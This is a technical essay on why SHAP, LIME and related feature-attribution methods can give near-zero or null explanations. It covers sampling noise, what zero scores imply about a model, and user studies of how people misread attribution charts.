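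LIME's weaker response has several possible causes, and Patel's design can't separate them. Any change in the prediction has to appear in SHAP's scores, whereas LIME's regression can put it in the constant term. LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that binning creates, which may smooth them away. LIME's noise may also hide an effect of similar size. The study covers one feature, one data set and one type of model, and it doesn't count null explanations.

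Patel's results do help with judging a null explanation from LIME. The package reports R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The median R² in Patel's experiment was about 0.62 with LIME's default binning switched back on. For the average case of the running example, R² is about 0.08 with four bins and zero with three, even though the model is linear. When scores are near zero and R² is this low, the model's output does vary among the samples, but the surrogate reproduces almost none of that variation.

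## Random signs in scores near zero

The zeros in the earlier examples come from formulas. SHAP and LIME usually estimate their scores from random samples, so a user who runs them on the same cases may instead see small positive and negative numbers, whose signs can change from run to run.

### How sampling turns a zero into a small number

An exact Shapley value requires v(S) for every group of features. Four features form 16 groups, but 30 features form more than a billion, so programs usually estimate the value from a random sample of groups. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes the basic procedure, which averages a feature's marginal contributions to many random groups, each computed with a random background row. The estimate is right on average, but any single run will miss the true value by some amount.

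In the running example, each recorded contribution of x₁ is 0.4 × (0.5 − b), where b is the value of x₁ in the background row. The contributions range from −0.2 to 0.2, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.121. The average of 100 draws therefore has a standard error of 0.012 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A second run has a one in 16 chance of repeating all four signs of the first.

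More draws make the bars shorter but leave the signs random. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, which *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed by repeating the estimation at several sizes. With 10,000 draws, the standard error for x₁ would be 0.001, but the estimate would still be equally likely to be positive or negative.

The standard errors after 100 draws are 0.012, 0.009, 0.006 and 0.003, in proportion to the weights, so they indicate importance better than the scores do here. Feature x₁ tends to get the longest bar only because its errors are larger.

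LIME has the same problem because it fits its regression to new random samples in each run. *Green LIME* (2025) calls the resulting instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Setting a random seed makes the runs identical, but each run then repeats the same sampling error.

Charts can hide how small these numbers are. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of SHAP and LIME, observed that SHAP still draws a long bar for every feature when all the contributions are low. If the software stretches the axis to fit the longest bar, a bar for a score of 0.012 can look as long as a bar for 0.4 in another chart. On an axis as wide as the output range, which is 1 in the running example, the 0.012 bar would take up about 1% of the width.

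### Främling's 50 runs

Främling measured this variation in 2023 for the case with all four features at 0.5. The experiments ran in R, with the iml package for Shapley values, the lime package for LIME and Främling's own ciu package for contextual importance and contextual influence. The model was a linear one that Främling had trained on all 194,481 rows, and it fitted them perfectly. Each method explained the case 50 times, with these averages:

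| Feature | Contextual importance | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| x₄ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Averaging 50 runs divides the noise by about seven, so individual runs strayed further from zero than the averages in the table. Främling reports that even the signs changed at random from one explanation to the next, and calls the Shapley and LIME bar charts misleading because of this. Contextual influence was exactly zero every time, so its explanation was still null but didn't change between runs. Its calculation always includes a feature's lowest and highest values, where a linear model reaches its extremes, so sampling adds no error.

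Reducing the noise by taking more draws would be slow, because halving the error of each score would take four times as many. In a related test, Främling estimated average absolute Shapley values 50 times, each from 1,000 random cases. This took nearly eight hours, compared with 12 minutes for contextual importance.

The second experiment used a boosted tree model that Främling trained on similar data from the non-linear function (R² = 0.992). The case had input values of 0.63, 0.63, 0.59 and 0.81, for which the function returns 0.235. In the table below, the exact Shapley values come from the function itself, and the estimates are again averages over 50 runs. The last column is contextual influence multiplied by 3.115, the width of the output range (−0.825 to 2.29).

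| Feature | Contextual importance | Exact Shapley value | Estimated Shapley value | LIME score | Contextual influence | Contextual influence in output units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.300 | −0.035 | −0.031 | −0.049 | −0.025 | −0.078 |
| x₂ | 0.128 | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.021 | −0.011 | −0.034 |
| x₃ | 0.321 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.095 | −0.049 | −0.153 |
| x₄ | 0.251 | −0.041 | −0.040 | 0.216 | −0.075 | −0.234 |

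The largest estimated Shapley value in magnitude, −0.040, is only 1.3% of the output range. LIME's scores for x₃ and x₄ are 3% and 7% of that range. Noise is unlikely to explain averages this large over 50 runs, and binning accounts for the score of x₄.

Contextual influence looks small mainly because it is a share of the output range, whereas Shapley values are in the units of the output. In output units, the contextual influence of x₄ is −0.234, which is larger in magnitude than LIME's 0.216 and opposite in sign. Of the three methods, only Shapley values come close to a null explanation here.

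The true Shapley values in this case aren't zero, so enough draws would reliably give the right signs. With 100 draws from the exact function, x₃ would get the wrong sign in about 42% of runs, x₁ and x₂ in about 9%, and x₄ in about 2%. Reducing the error rate for x₃ to 2.5% would take roughly 9,000 draws.

### Repeated runs on real data

In Patel's repeat runs on census data, the score for age typically changed by 0.0003 between two Kernel SHAP runs and by 0.0022 between two LIME runs. As a share of each explanation's total, LIME was about five times as noisy as Kernel SHAP. The SHAP runs appear to have used the same 40 background rows, so their figure probably leaves out the noise from choosing those rows.

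That omission could matter a lot. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* explained the same predictions five times, with 100 new background rows each time. One of its data sets, on credit risk, has only ten features, so Kernel SHAP can evaluate all 1,024 groups of features. The differences between runs should then come from the background rows. For one neural network, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. Yet almost no pair of runs looked unstable when measured by the distance between their scores.

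For several types of model, feature rankings were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. The paper counts a predicted risk below 10% as confident. Because 6.7% of people in this data set fell seriously behind on a debt, such a prediction is usually close to the base value, and its scores add up to very little. The paper suggests that small scores leave small gaps between features, so slight fluctuations can reorder them.

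Signs can also change on real data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) computed LIME scores for a random forest trained on German credit data, then changed the kernel width slightly, and 20% of the scores changed sign. LIME normally draws new samples for each run, so sampling noise may have caused some of these changes.

### Exact scores

Some models don't need sampling. Linear models have a formula for exact Shapley values, and TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), computes exact values for tree models when it uses a fixed background. For other models with few features, a program can evaluate every group of features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) points out that the variance is then zero, as long as the method of estimating v(S) stays the same.

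Främling could have avoided the sampling noise in both experiments by using methods made for linear models and for trees, but chose to leave out model-specific methods. For the linear model, exact calculation would have replaced the random bars with four zeros, making the explanation repeatable but still null.

Even an exact calculation depends on the background rows the user supplies. If x₁ averages 0.512 in a sample of 100 rows, the case with x₁ = 0.5 scores −0.005 in every run, but a different 100 rows could have made the score positive. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a sign is meaningful. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found a similar problem with backgrounds condensed by k-means clustering into a few typical cases. The runs agreed well with each other, but their top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training data.

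Patel notes that Kernel SHAP's default settings in the shap library include a feature selection step that can also set scores to exactly zero. Patel switched this step off. A printed zero may therefore mean that the program dropped the feature from its regression, even if the feature's true score is small but not zero.

### Confidence intervals and stable rankings

When sampling is unavoidable, the program can estimate its own error. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% confidence interval for a sampled Shapley value:

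φ ± 1.96 × σ/√T

Here σ is the standard deviation of the T sampled contributions. If the interval includes zero, the sign is undetermined. For x₁ in the running example, 100 draws give an interval of about ±0.024, and narrowing it to ±0.001 would take about 56,000 draws. For LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker suggest using the standard error formulas for regression coefficients.

Some packages already report such errors. For example, *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) prints a standard deviation for every Shapley value. The standard deviation covers only the error from sampling groups of features, not any error in estimating v(S) for each group.

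The package's stopping rule is less helpful for null explanations. For each case, it divides the largest standard deviation of any score by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Sampling stops when the median of this ratio over all explained cases falls below a threshold, such as 0.01. If a case's true scores are all zero, the gap comes entirely from the sampling noise that the standard deviation measures. Both shrink together, so the ratio hardly improves until the program has covered nearly every group. Because the rule uses the median, sampling can stop while the scores for such cases are still mostly noise. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) also compares the largest standard error with the span of the scores, so it has the same weakness.

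Goldwasser and Hooker test rankings instead of individual scores. In the simplest case, their test checks whether the gap between two features is large compared with the combined error of their scores. They tried it on 30 cases from the German credit data, running the Shapley estimation 50 times for each. At a 5% error rate, the test couldn't confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

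They also offer algorithms that keep sampling until the top ranks are secure. Halving the gap between two features' scores quadruples the number of draws needed, so a null explanation would reach any limit on draws first. The algorithm then returns the scores with the message "Failed to verify", which is more useful than an arbitrary ranking.

Users can apply these tests to absolute scores, but this is risky near zero. The tests assume unbiased estimates, but when the true score is zero, the absolute value of the estimate averages about 0.8 standard errors. The feature with the noisiest score would then tend to rank first, as x₁ does in the running example.

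A ranking can group features whose order can't be established. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) does this with tiers, for example placing features 1 and 2 together above feature 3. The paper deals with uncertainty in the outputs of a tree's leaves, but tiers would suit sampling error too. A null explanation would put all the features in a single tier.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) derives confidence intervals for a feature's average absolute score over a population. A narrow interval can show that a feature usually has influence, but it can't show the sign of one person's score.

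### What a chart should show

Some participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, suggested showing only features with scores above a cut-off. This would remove the random bars, but in a null explanation it would remove every bar, and readers could mistake the blank chart for a software fault or conclude that no feature matters.

It seems better to keep all the features and fix the axis to the range of the model's output, so that a score of 0.01 looks small. Each bar needs an error range, and bars whose range includes zero should have a neutral colour instead of the usual red or blue. Designers also need to choose the smallest score worth showing as a real difference, because with enough draws even a score of 0.001 can be clearly different from zero.

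Error ranges need careful presentation. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) piloted violin plots of uncertainty, but many lay users had trouble learning to read them, so the final design printed a single number next to each score. In *FINCH* (2025), a small study of experienced machine learning users, one participant mistook the uncertainty of the explanation for the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

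A note above the chart could prevent that confusion. For the running example, it might read, "The prediction is 0.50, the same as the average. No feature's score differs from zero by more than the error in calculating it."

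## What a zero score says about the model

If a model never uses a feature, the feature's Shapley value is zero under the usual definition. But a feature can also score zero in a case where changing it would change the prediction. A zero score for age on one applicant therefore doesn't show that a lender's model ignores age.

### The unused-feature rule

Interventional SHAP, the usual version, fills in missing features from the background distribution. If the output never depends on feature i, replacing i's background value with the case's value never changes v(S), so i's score is zero. This holds even if i is correlated with features that the model does use.

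A nonzero exact score therefore proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, but a zero alone does not prove whether the model uses it. In the running example, x₁ has the largest weight but scores zero in all 9,261 rows where it equals 0.5. If the features are independent, an exact zero in every possible case would prove that the feature is unused, because a score combines the feature's own effect with shares of its interactions, and these can cancel in some cases but not in all of them.

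*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes the rule as half of a two-part requirement for attribution methods. The other half, a limited converse, requires that if a case and its reference differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Scores can still be zero against a background distribution, where positive and negative comparisons can cancel.

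The conditional version of SHAP makes a weaker guarantee: an unused feature is certain to score zero only if it is also independent of the other features. Otherwise it can get a nonzero score for carrying information about a used feature, as seven of the ten features did in the diabetes model described earlier. Under this definition, neither a zero nor a nonzero score establishes whether the model uses a feature.

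### Scores and the model's behaviour near the case

One might still hope that a small score means the model is insensitive to the feature near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a random guess. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus the base value.
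- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score then depends only on its own curve.
- The reference includes cases outside the neighbourhood that we want to know about.
- The class of models is rich enough to change outside the neighbourhood while staying the same inside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose we use a feature's score from either method to decide between two claims about the model near the case, such as "flat" and "steep". In the worst case, this works no better than a coin toss, because the share of flat models we judge correctly and the share of steep models we judge correctly add up to no more than 100%.

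A model with one feature, spread evenly from 0 to 1, is enough to see why. Let the output be 5(x − 0.5) between 0.4 and 0.6, and a constant c everywhere else. At x = 0.5 the prediction is 0 and the base value is 0.8c, so the score is −0.8c. Now replace the steep middle with a flat stretch at 0. The prediction, base value and score all stay the same. If c is 0, both models give a score of zero at x = 0.5, although one has a slope of 5 there and the other has no slope at all. (The jumps at 0.4 and 0.6 aren't essential. Short ramps would make both models continuous.)

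The theorem doesn't apply to a class of linear models, because their slope can't change outside the neighbourhood. For these models, we can calculate a feature's weight from its score if we know the feature's value and mean. With x₁ at 0.9 in the running example, we divide the score of 0.16 by the distance from the mean, 0.4, and get the weight of 0.4. With x₁ at 0.5, the score and the distance are both zero, so we can't recover the weight. We therefore can't learn the weights from a null explanation of an average case, even for a linear model.

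This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores for trained networks are misleading in this way. But Bilodeau and colleagues point to clinical trial researchers who made the mistake of taking Shapley values near zero to mean no effect. Bilodeau's group recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods.

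### Relevant features that score zero

Some researchers in formal logic go further and argue that Shapley values are the wrong measure even when they are exact. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, start from sets of features that guarantee the prediction. If the features in such a set keep their present values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks this guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

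Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small model in which the relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant one doesn't. It has two features that can each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is (1, 1). Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so it is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 with no features known, 1 with feature 1 known, and 1.25 with feature 2 known. Adding feature 1 first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 average to zero, so feature 1 scores zero. Feature 2 contributes 0.5 if added first and nothing if added second, so it scores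 0.25. Yet changing feature 1 would raise the output to 1.5, while changing feature 2 would leave it at 1.

The problem can also occur in continuous models. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features that each range from 0 to 2. At the point (1, 1), feature 1 has a score of zero and feature 2 has a nonzero score. Yet with their chosen settings, moving feature 1 across its range would take the output from 0 to 3, while moving feature 2 would leave it at 1.

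Another of their examples is less convincing because its zero score depends on how the classes are numbered. The classifier's classes are numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the relevant feature scores exactly zero. If we renumber class 7 as class 3, the feature's score rises to 0.22, although the classifier still sorts every case the same way. Users normally apply SHAP to the probability of a class, where this problem doesn't arise.

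To see how common such mismatches are, Marques-Silva and Huang computed exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 11.9% of the functions, a relevant feature scored zero in at least one case. In 3.96%, an irrelevant feature also had a nonzero score in the same case. These percentages are high partly because a mismatch in any one of a function's 16 cases is enough to count the function. Counted by case, the rates are about 4.1% and 0.5%. Most of these functions also don't resemble trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for functions with any number of yes-or-no features, but does not establish how such functions are distributed.

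None of the million or so cases in the count can be an exact null explanation. The prediction is always 0 or 1, while the base value of a non-constant function lies strictly between them, so the scores never add up to zero. These results are about single features that score zero, which is a wider problem than null explanations.

### Corrected scores

The same researchers propose keeping the Shapley formula but applying it to a different function v. Their v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. For numerical outputs, the user chooses a tolerance, and output changes smaller than that don't count. With this change, a feature's score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature model above, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

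Corrected scores are never negative, and they add up to 1 whenever the prediction can change by more than the tolerance. That rules out a null explanation for any such case. But they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, and their sizes depend on the tolerance. These are the corrected scores for the average case of the running example:

| Tolerance | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
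|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no tolerance, we have to fix all four features to guarantee an output of exactly 0.5, so they share the credit equally, whatever their weights. With a tolerance of 0.5 or more, no change to the features can move the output outside the tolerance, so the four zeros are correct.

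The program nuSHAP estimates these scores. Checking a guarantee over every possible input is too slow for complex models, so nuSHAP can check it over a sample instead. The scores then depend heavily on the sample. If the sample is the training data and no other row shares any of the case's values, each feature on its own appears to guarantee the prediction, so all the features get equal credit, as they do in the conditional version of SHAP.

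Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 data sets, using the samples that SHAP had drawn. They measured how closely the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top ranks, and concluded that there was "essentially no correlation". That is true for images of handwritten digits, where the average agreement was 0.00, but not for a data set about iris flowers, where it was 0.84. Two random rankings of the four iris features would average only about 0.41.

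Low agreement can't show which method is right, since the two measure different things by design. On digit images, nuSHAP was faster, taking 49 seconds per image compared with 281 for SHAP, but it was slower on some of the small data sets.

Proponents still hold this position. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP "a myth". The exact logical alternative also has limits, and the talk's slides listed neural networks among the models for which computing even one minimal set was impractical as of 2022.

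### Nonzero scores for features that don't matter

In the two-feature model, SHAP also made the opposite mistake by giving credit to a feature that couldn't change the prediction. *Regional Explanations* studies this mistake with a model that switches between two formulas. If x₆ is zero or negative, the output is x₁ + x₂. If x₆ is positive, the output is x₃ + x₄. All the features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

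When x₆ = −0.5, x₁ and x₂ are 0.2, and x₃ and x₄ are 0.9, the prediction is 0.4 and doesn't depend on x₃ or x₄. In half of the joining orders, x₃ comes before x₆, so SHAP is still averaging over both formulas and x₃ contributes half its value. In the other orders it contributes nothing. Its score is therefore a quarter of its value, or 0.225. The score for x₁ is three quarters of its value, or 0.15, so x₃ ranks above x₁ even though the model isn't using x₃ here.

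The paper proves that the same thing can happen in any model made of linear pieces, a class that includes many neural networks. This is consistent with the unused-feature rule, although the paper's abstract could suggest otherwise. In the paper's formula, a feature always scores zero if it has no weight in any piece and plays no part in choosing the piece. The features with misplaced credit have an effect somewhere else in the model.

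The proposed alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much the prediction error grows for each case when a feature is left out. It then groups cases with similar error patterns and gives every case in a group the group's average. The paper tested it on three switching models. The table shows the share of top-ranked features that the model was really using:

| Model | R-LOCO | Same measure without groups | SHAP | LIME |
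|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 97% | 50% | 41% | 53% |
| Curved formulas | 86% | 50% | 30% | 43% |
| Formulas with interactions | 67% | 50% | 44% | 44% |

SHAP's 41% for the linear formulas is hard to reconcile with the exact scores. The features a formula uses get three quarters of their value and the others get a quarter, so ranking by absolute score should put the right features on top about 80% of the time. Ranking by signed score, which puts large negative scores at the bottom, would give about 47%. SHAP does sometimes rank unused features above used ones, but probably less often than the table suggests.

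On real data, the paper set each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's performance fell. R-LOCO beat every other method on diabetes data, but on California housing data it was best only for the top three features.

R-LOCO wouldn't reliably prevent null explanations. In the running example, leaving out feature j adds a squared error of wⱼ²(xⱼ − 0.5)², which is zero when the feature has its average value. Using these errors to form groups would tend to group the average case with other nearly average cases, so the group's scores would also be small.

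A feature that the model uses may still have no connection with what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that LIME and both versions of SHAP give nonzero scores to such features, called suppressor variables. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor's nonzero score correctly shows that the model uses it, but doesn't mean that the sensor detects the signal.

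### Zero as an answer to "why not the reference's prediction?"

The best defence of attribution scores is that they are contrastive, meaning that they explain why the model made this prediction rather than the reference's. If a student's grade in a course matches the comparison group's, that course can't explain a difference between their averages, so zero is the right score however many credits the course carries. The mistake is to treat the zero as evidence about what would change the prediction.

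This works well when the reference is a single point and the feature has the same value in both. It is weaker when the reference is a background distribution. The scores in the two-feature model are averages over four separate comparisons with the case (1, 1):

| Reference | Its output | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
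| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The comparison with (0, 0) accounts for all of feature 2's score. Feature 1's zero is correct only as an average of two opposite scores, and it is wrong for both of the references where feature 1 differs. The same is true of x₁ in the running example, and of the product x₁x₂ at (0, 5), where both scores were zero.

The defence is also weak when the prediction equals the base value, because there is then no difference to explain. In two of the earlier examples, x₁ + x₂ at (1, −1) and "exclusive or" at (1, 1), two changed features offset each other exactly. The scores show this for the sum, where they are 1 and −1, but not for "exclusive or", where both are zero.

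Accepting the defence also means giving up some of what supporters of Shapley values promised. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that the scores would reflect "any effect the features might have" on a classifier's output. A contrastive reading can't support that claim, and it fits badly with Lundberg and Lee's label, "importance".

The contrastive question may not be the one the person receiving the explanation needs answered, either. Suppose a lender uses the running example's function and approves applicants who reach 0.6. An applicant with 0.5 in every feature gets a prediction of 0.5 and is refused. The four zeros correctly show that nothing separates this applicant from the average, but the average applicant is refused too. Querying the model directly is more useful because it shows that raising x₁ to 0.75, x₂ to about 0.83 or x₃ to 1 would each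 be enough for approval, while raising x₄ alone would not.

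## How people read attribution scores

Suppose the lender from the previous section sends its refused applicant a SHAP chart titled "Feature importance". All four bars are empty, and it isn't clear from the title that they compare this applicant with the average one.

### Three mistaken readings

The applicant could draw at least three wrong conclusions:

- "The model ignores these features." In fact, it uses all four.
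- "Nothing I change would matter." Raising x₁ to 0.75 would turn the refusal into an approval.
- "The decision had no reasons." The lender refused because 0.50 falls short of the 0.60 needed for approval, but the chart only compares the applicant with the average.

Correcting one of these mistakes may not correct the others. An applicant who learns that the model uses all four features might still believe that they can't change the result.

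Främling warned of misunderstandings but didn't test for them or say which ones to expect. The user studies below tested ordinary explanations, and none reports showing people an explanation whose scores were all near zero, so they can only suggest how people would read a null one.

### Reading a score as a forecast

The best evidence for the second mistake comes from *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which participants saw SHAP charts for the predicted price of a house in Boston. Some questions were about what would happen to the prediction if a certain feature increased. Nobody can tell this from SHAP scores alone, yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall.

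People who read a score as a forecast would presumably take a zero to mean that changing the feature does nothing. But Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense, for instance that more crime lowers house prices. Someone reasoning this way might see a zero for crime and still expect more crime to lower the price. The study can't separate the two explanations because its features had meaningful names.

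Common sense seems to affect how people read these charts. In a trial run for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, participants read their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" into the explanations, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Familiar names may therefore protect some people from the second mistake, but not reliably, because a model may not match common sense and some feature names mean nothing to an outsider.

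### What people infer from importance charts

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two.

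One of the four was a bar chart of feature importance, which looked much like a SHAP chart but described the whole model instead of one case. Participants judged the settled statement correctly 68% of the time. One open statement was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart couldn't settle this because it showed how important each feature was, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Judging by the paper's regression model, about 20% of participants recognised this, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing. Those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

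The study also suggests where the first mistake could come from. About half of the participants saw explanations of a decision tree that used only three of its seven features. The statement that insulin "does not affect the model's predictions" counted as correct for that tree's importance chart. Zero importance in such a chart means that the model ignores the feature, as does a zero coefficient in a linear model.

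People who know these older tools therefore have a good reason to misread a zero from SHAP. Most of the 46 technically trained participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* knew these tools. They often said they interpreted models using importance plots for decision trees or the coefficients of linear models, and only 12 had experience with explanation methods such as LIME.

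Xuan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Michael Chromik and others, in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single cases. An applicant does the same when they see that age scored zero in their own case and conclude that the model ignores age.

### Charts that show the base value

SHAP's software offers charts that show more than the scores. A waterfall plot starts at the base value and adds one score after another until it reaches the prediction. A force plot draws positive and negative scores in opposite directions along a single line. For the refused applicant, a waterfall plot would start and end at 0.50, so it would at least show that the prediction equals the average.

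Collaris and colleagues compared both designs with plain bar charts in two online experiments, with 267 and 279 participants. Participants saw two of the three designs, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each. The table gives a typical participant's chance of answering correctly with a bar chart, calculated from the regression for the first experiment.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Example | Chance of a correct answer |
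|---|---|---|---|
| Size of scores | 2 | Is this feature among the top three contributors? | 87% |
| Direction | 4 | Does this feature have a positive or negative impact? | 44% |
| Additivity | 3 | What is the combined effect of these two features? | 49% |

The direction questions include the ones about increasing a feature, which SHAP scores can't answer.

Waterfall plots did no better than bar charts overall, even on additivity, which their design emphasises. They had a slight advantage on direction and additivity when participants saw them second. Force plots did worse, and participants using them had about a 77% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly. In the second experiment, the researchers made the waterfall plot read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive scores to the right, but neither change helped noticeably. In the combined data, people who reported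 knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

These results don't rule out a benefit for null explanations. Participants could work out the combined effect of two features by adding two bars, without looking at the base value. In a more relevant question, they had to find the smallest set of features that would put the price above a certain amount. Few people answered correctly, although 52% would have been right if any set that reached that amount had counted, not just the smallest. Showing the base value has little downside, but there is no good evidence that people use it.

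### Cases near the decision boundary

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* comes closer to testing explanations with small scores. A neural network classified Boston homes as low-, medium- or high-priced. Twenty-two participants saw SHAP explanations and 24 saw LIME explanations. They studied explanations for three low-priced homes, then answered four questions about how the features affected the model's output for each of two new low-priced homes. The model was confident about the first home, while the second was closer to the boundary between two price classes. A correct answer earned two points and a wrong one lost a point.

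| Method | Average score, confident case | Average score, case nearer the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

The drop for SHAP was statistically significant, but the small rise for LIME was not. The researchers also asked 20 participants which home had been harder. Fifteen named the confident case, but none of the 15 had answered the questions about the other home correctly. They apparently felt they were getting better at reading the charts when they weren't.

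A prediction near a decision boundary isn't necessarily near the base value. The lender's boundary is 0.6 and its base value is 0.5, so an applicant right at the boundary has SHAP scores that add up to 0.10. Each condition also had only one home, and everyone saw the confident case first, so something peculiar to the second home could have caused the drop. The result is reason to suspect that people struggle with SHAP charts for borderline cases, but it doesn't show that small scores are the cause.

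In the same study, participants then saw additional explained examples from near the boundary, including homes that the model had misclassified. The number who correctly predicted the model's output rose from 7 to 12 with SHAP and from 4 to 15 with LIME. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the test homes and questions were the same as in the previous task and no group repeated them without the extra examples.

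### Adding context to the scores

A few sentences of explanation might help people who would misread a chart alone. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. The participants advised a fictional customer about the price a model had set for her car insurance. All of them saw SHAP scores, with one card for each feature.

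Half of the participants also got context. An introduction told them how the model estimated the price and how to read the cards. On each card, an insurance expert explained why the feature could matter, and an extra card said that the model didn't use gender. Separately, half of the participants could explore the explanation by sorting the cards and looking up the price for other values of a feature. This gave four versions of the interface, with 20 people each:

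| Interface | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Scores and context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Scores and exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Scores, context and exploration | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Context raised the average number of correct answers from 14.34 to 15.49, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The data are consistent with anything from no gain to about 2.4 more correct answers. Satisfaction rose much more clearly, from 3.96 to 4.68 (p = 0.0003). A lender that judged its wording by customer satisfaction could therefore overestimate how much customers had understood.

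Exploration is especially relevant to null explanations because it shows what would happen if a feature had another value. It increased participants' satisfaction but not the number of correct answers. However, the questions covered which features affected the price, in which direction, and whether the effects would be the same for another person. They did not test whether participants could find a change that would lower Marianne's price, so the study may have missed the main benefit of exploration.

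The questionnaire would also have been ambiguous for a null explanation. One type of statement was "Feature X impacts the prediction Marianne gets". If the feature scores zero but changing it would change the price, both "true" and "false" are defensible, depending on whether "impacts" refers to importance or influence.

Bove and colleagues didn't test a sentence naming the reference or a display of the base value on its own. They note that they had too few participants to separate the effects of the different kinds of context. Their experiment suggests that explanatory text may help, but it can't show which sentences do.

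### Confidence without accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested people on decisions instead of quiz questions. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews in which they saw the model's output and decided whether a case was risky. Most reviews also included a bar chart and written reasons based on one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in missing features. The rest had no explanation, as a control.

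None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. One version used the mean of each feature as a single reference point, which gives every average case a null explanation. The odds of a correct decision with this version were 1.05 times those without an explanation, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 1.5. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.49 times as high. According to the abstract, explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but judging by the paper's standard errors, only four of the eight versions clearly did.

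These figures average over all cases, so they don't show how analysts reacted to charts where every score was near zero. An analyst might take a null explanation to mean that nothing about a transaction is suspicious, or might trust the model less because its prediction seems to have no basis. The researchers have released measurements from the reviews. If these are detailed enough to recalculate the attribution scores, someone could check whether analysts' confidence and accuracy differed between cases with near-zero scores and other cases.

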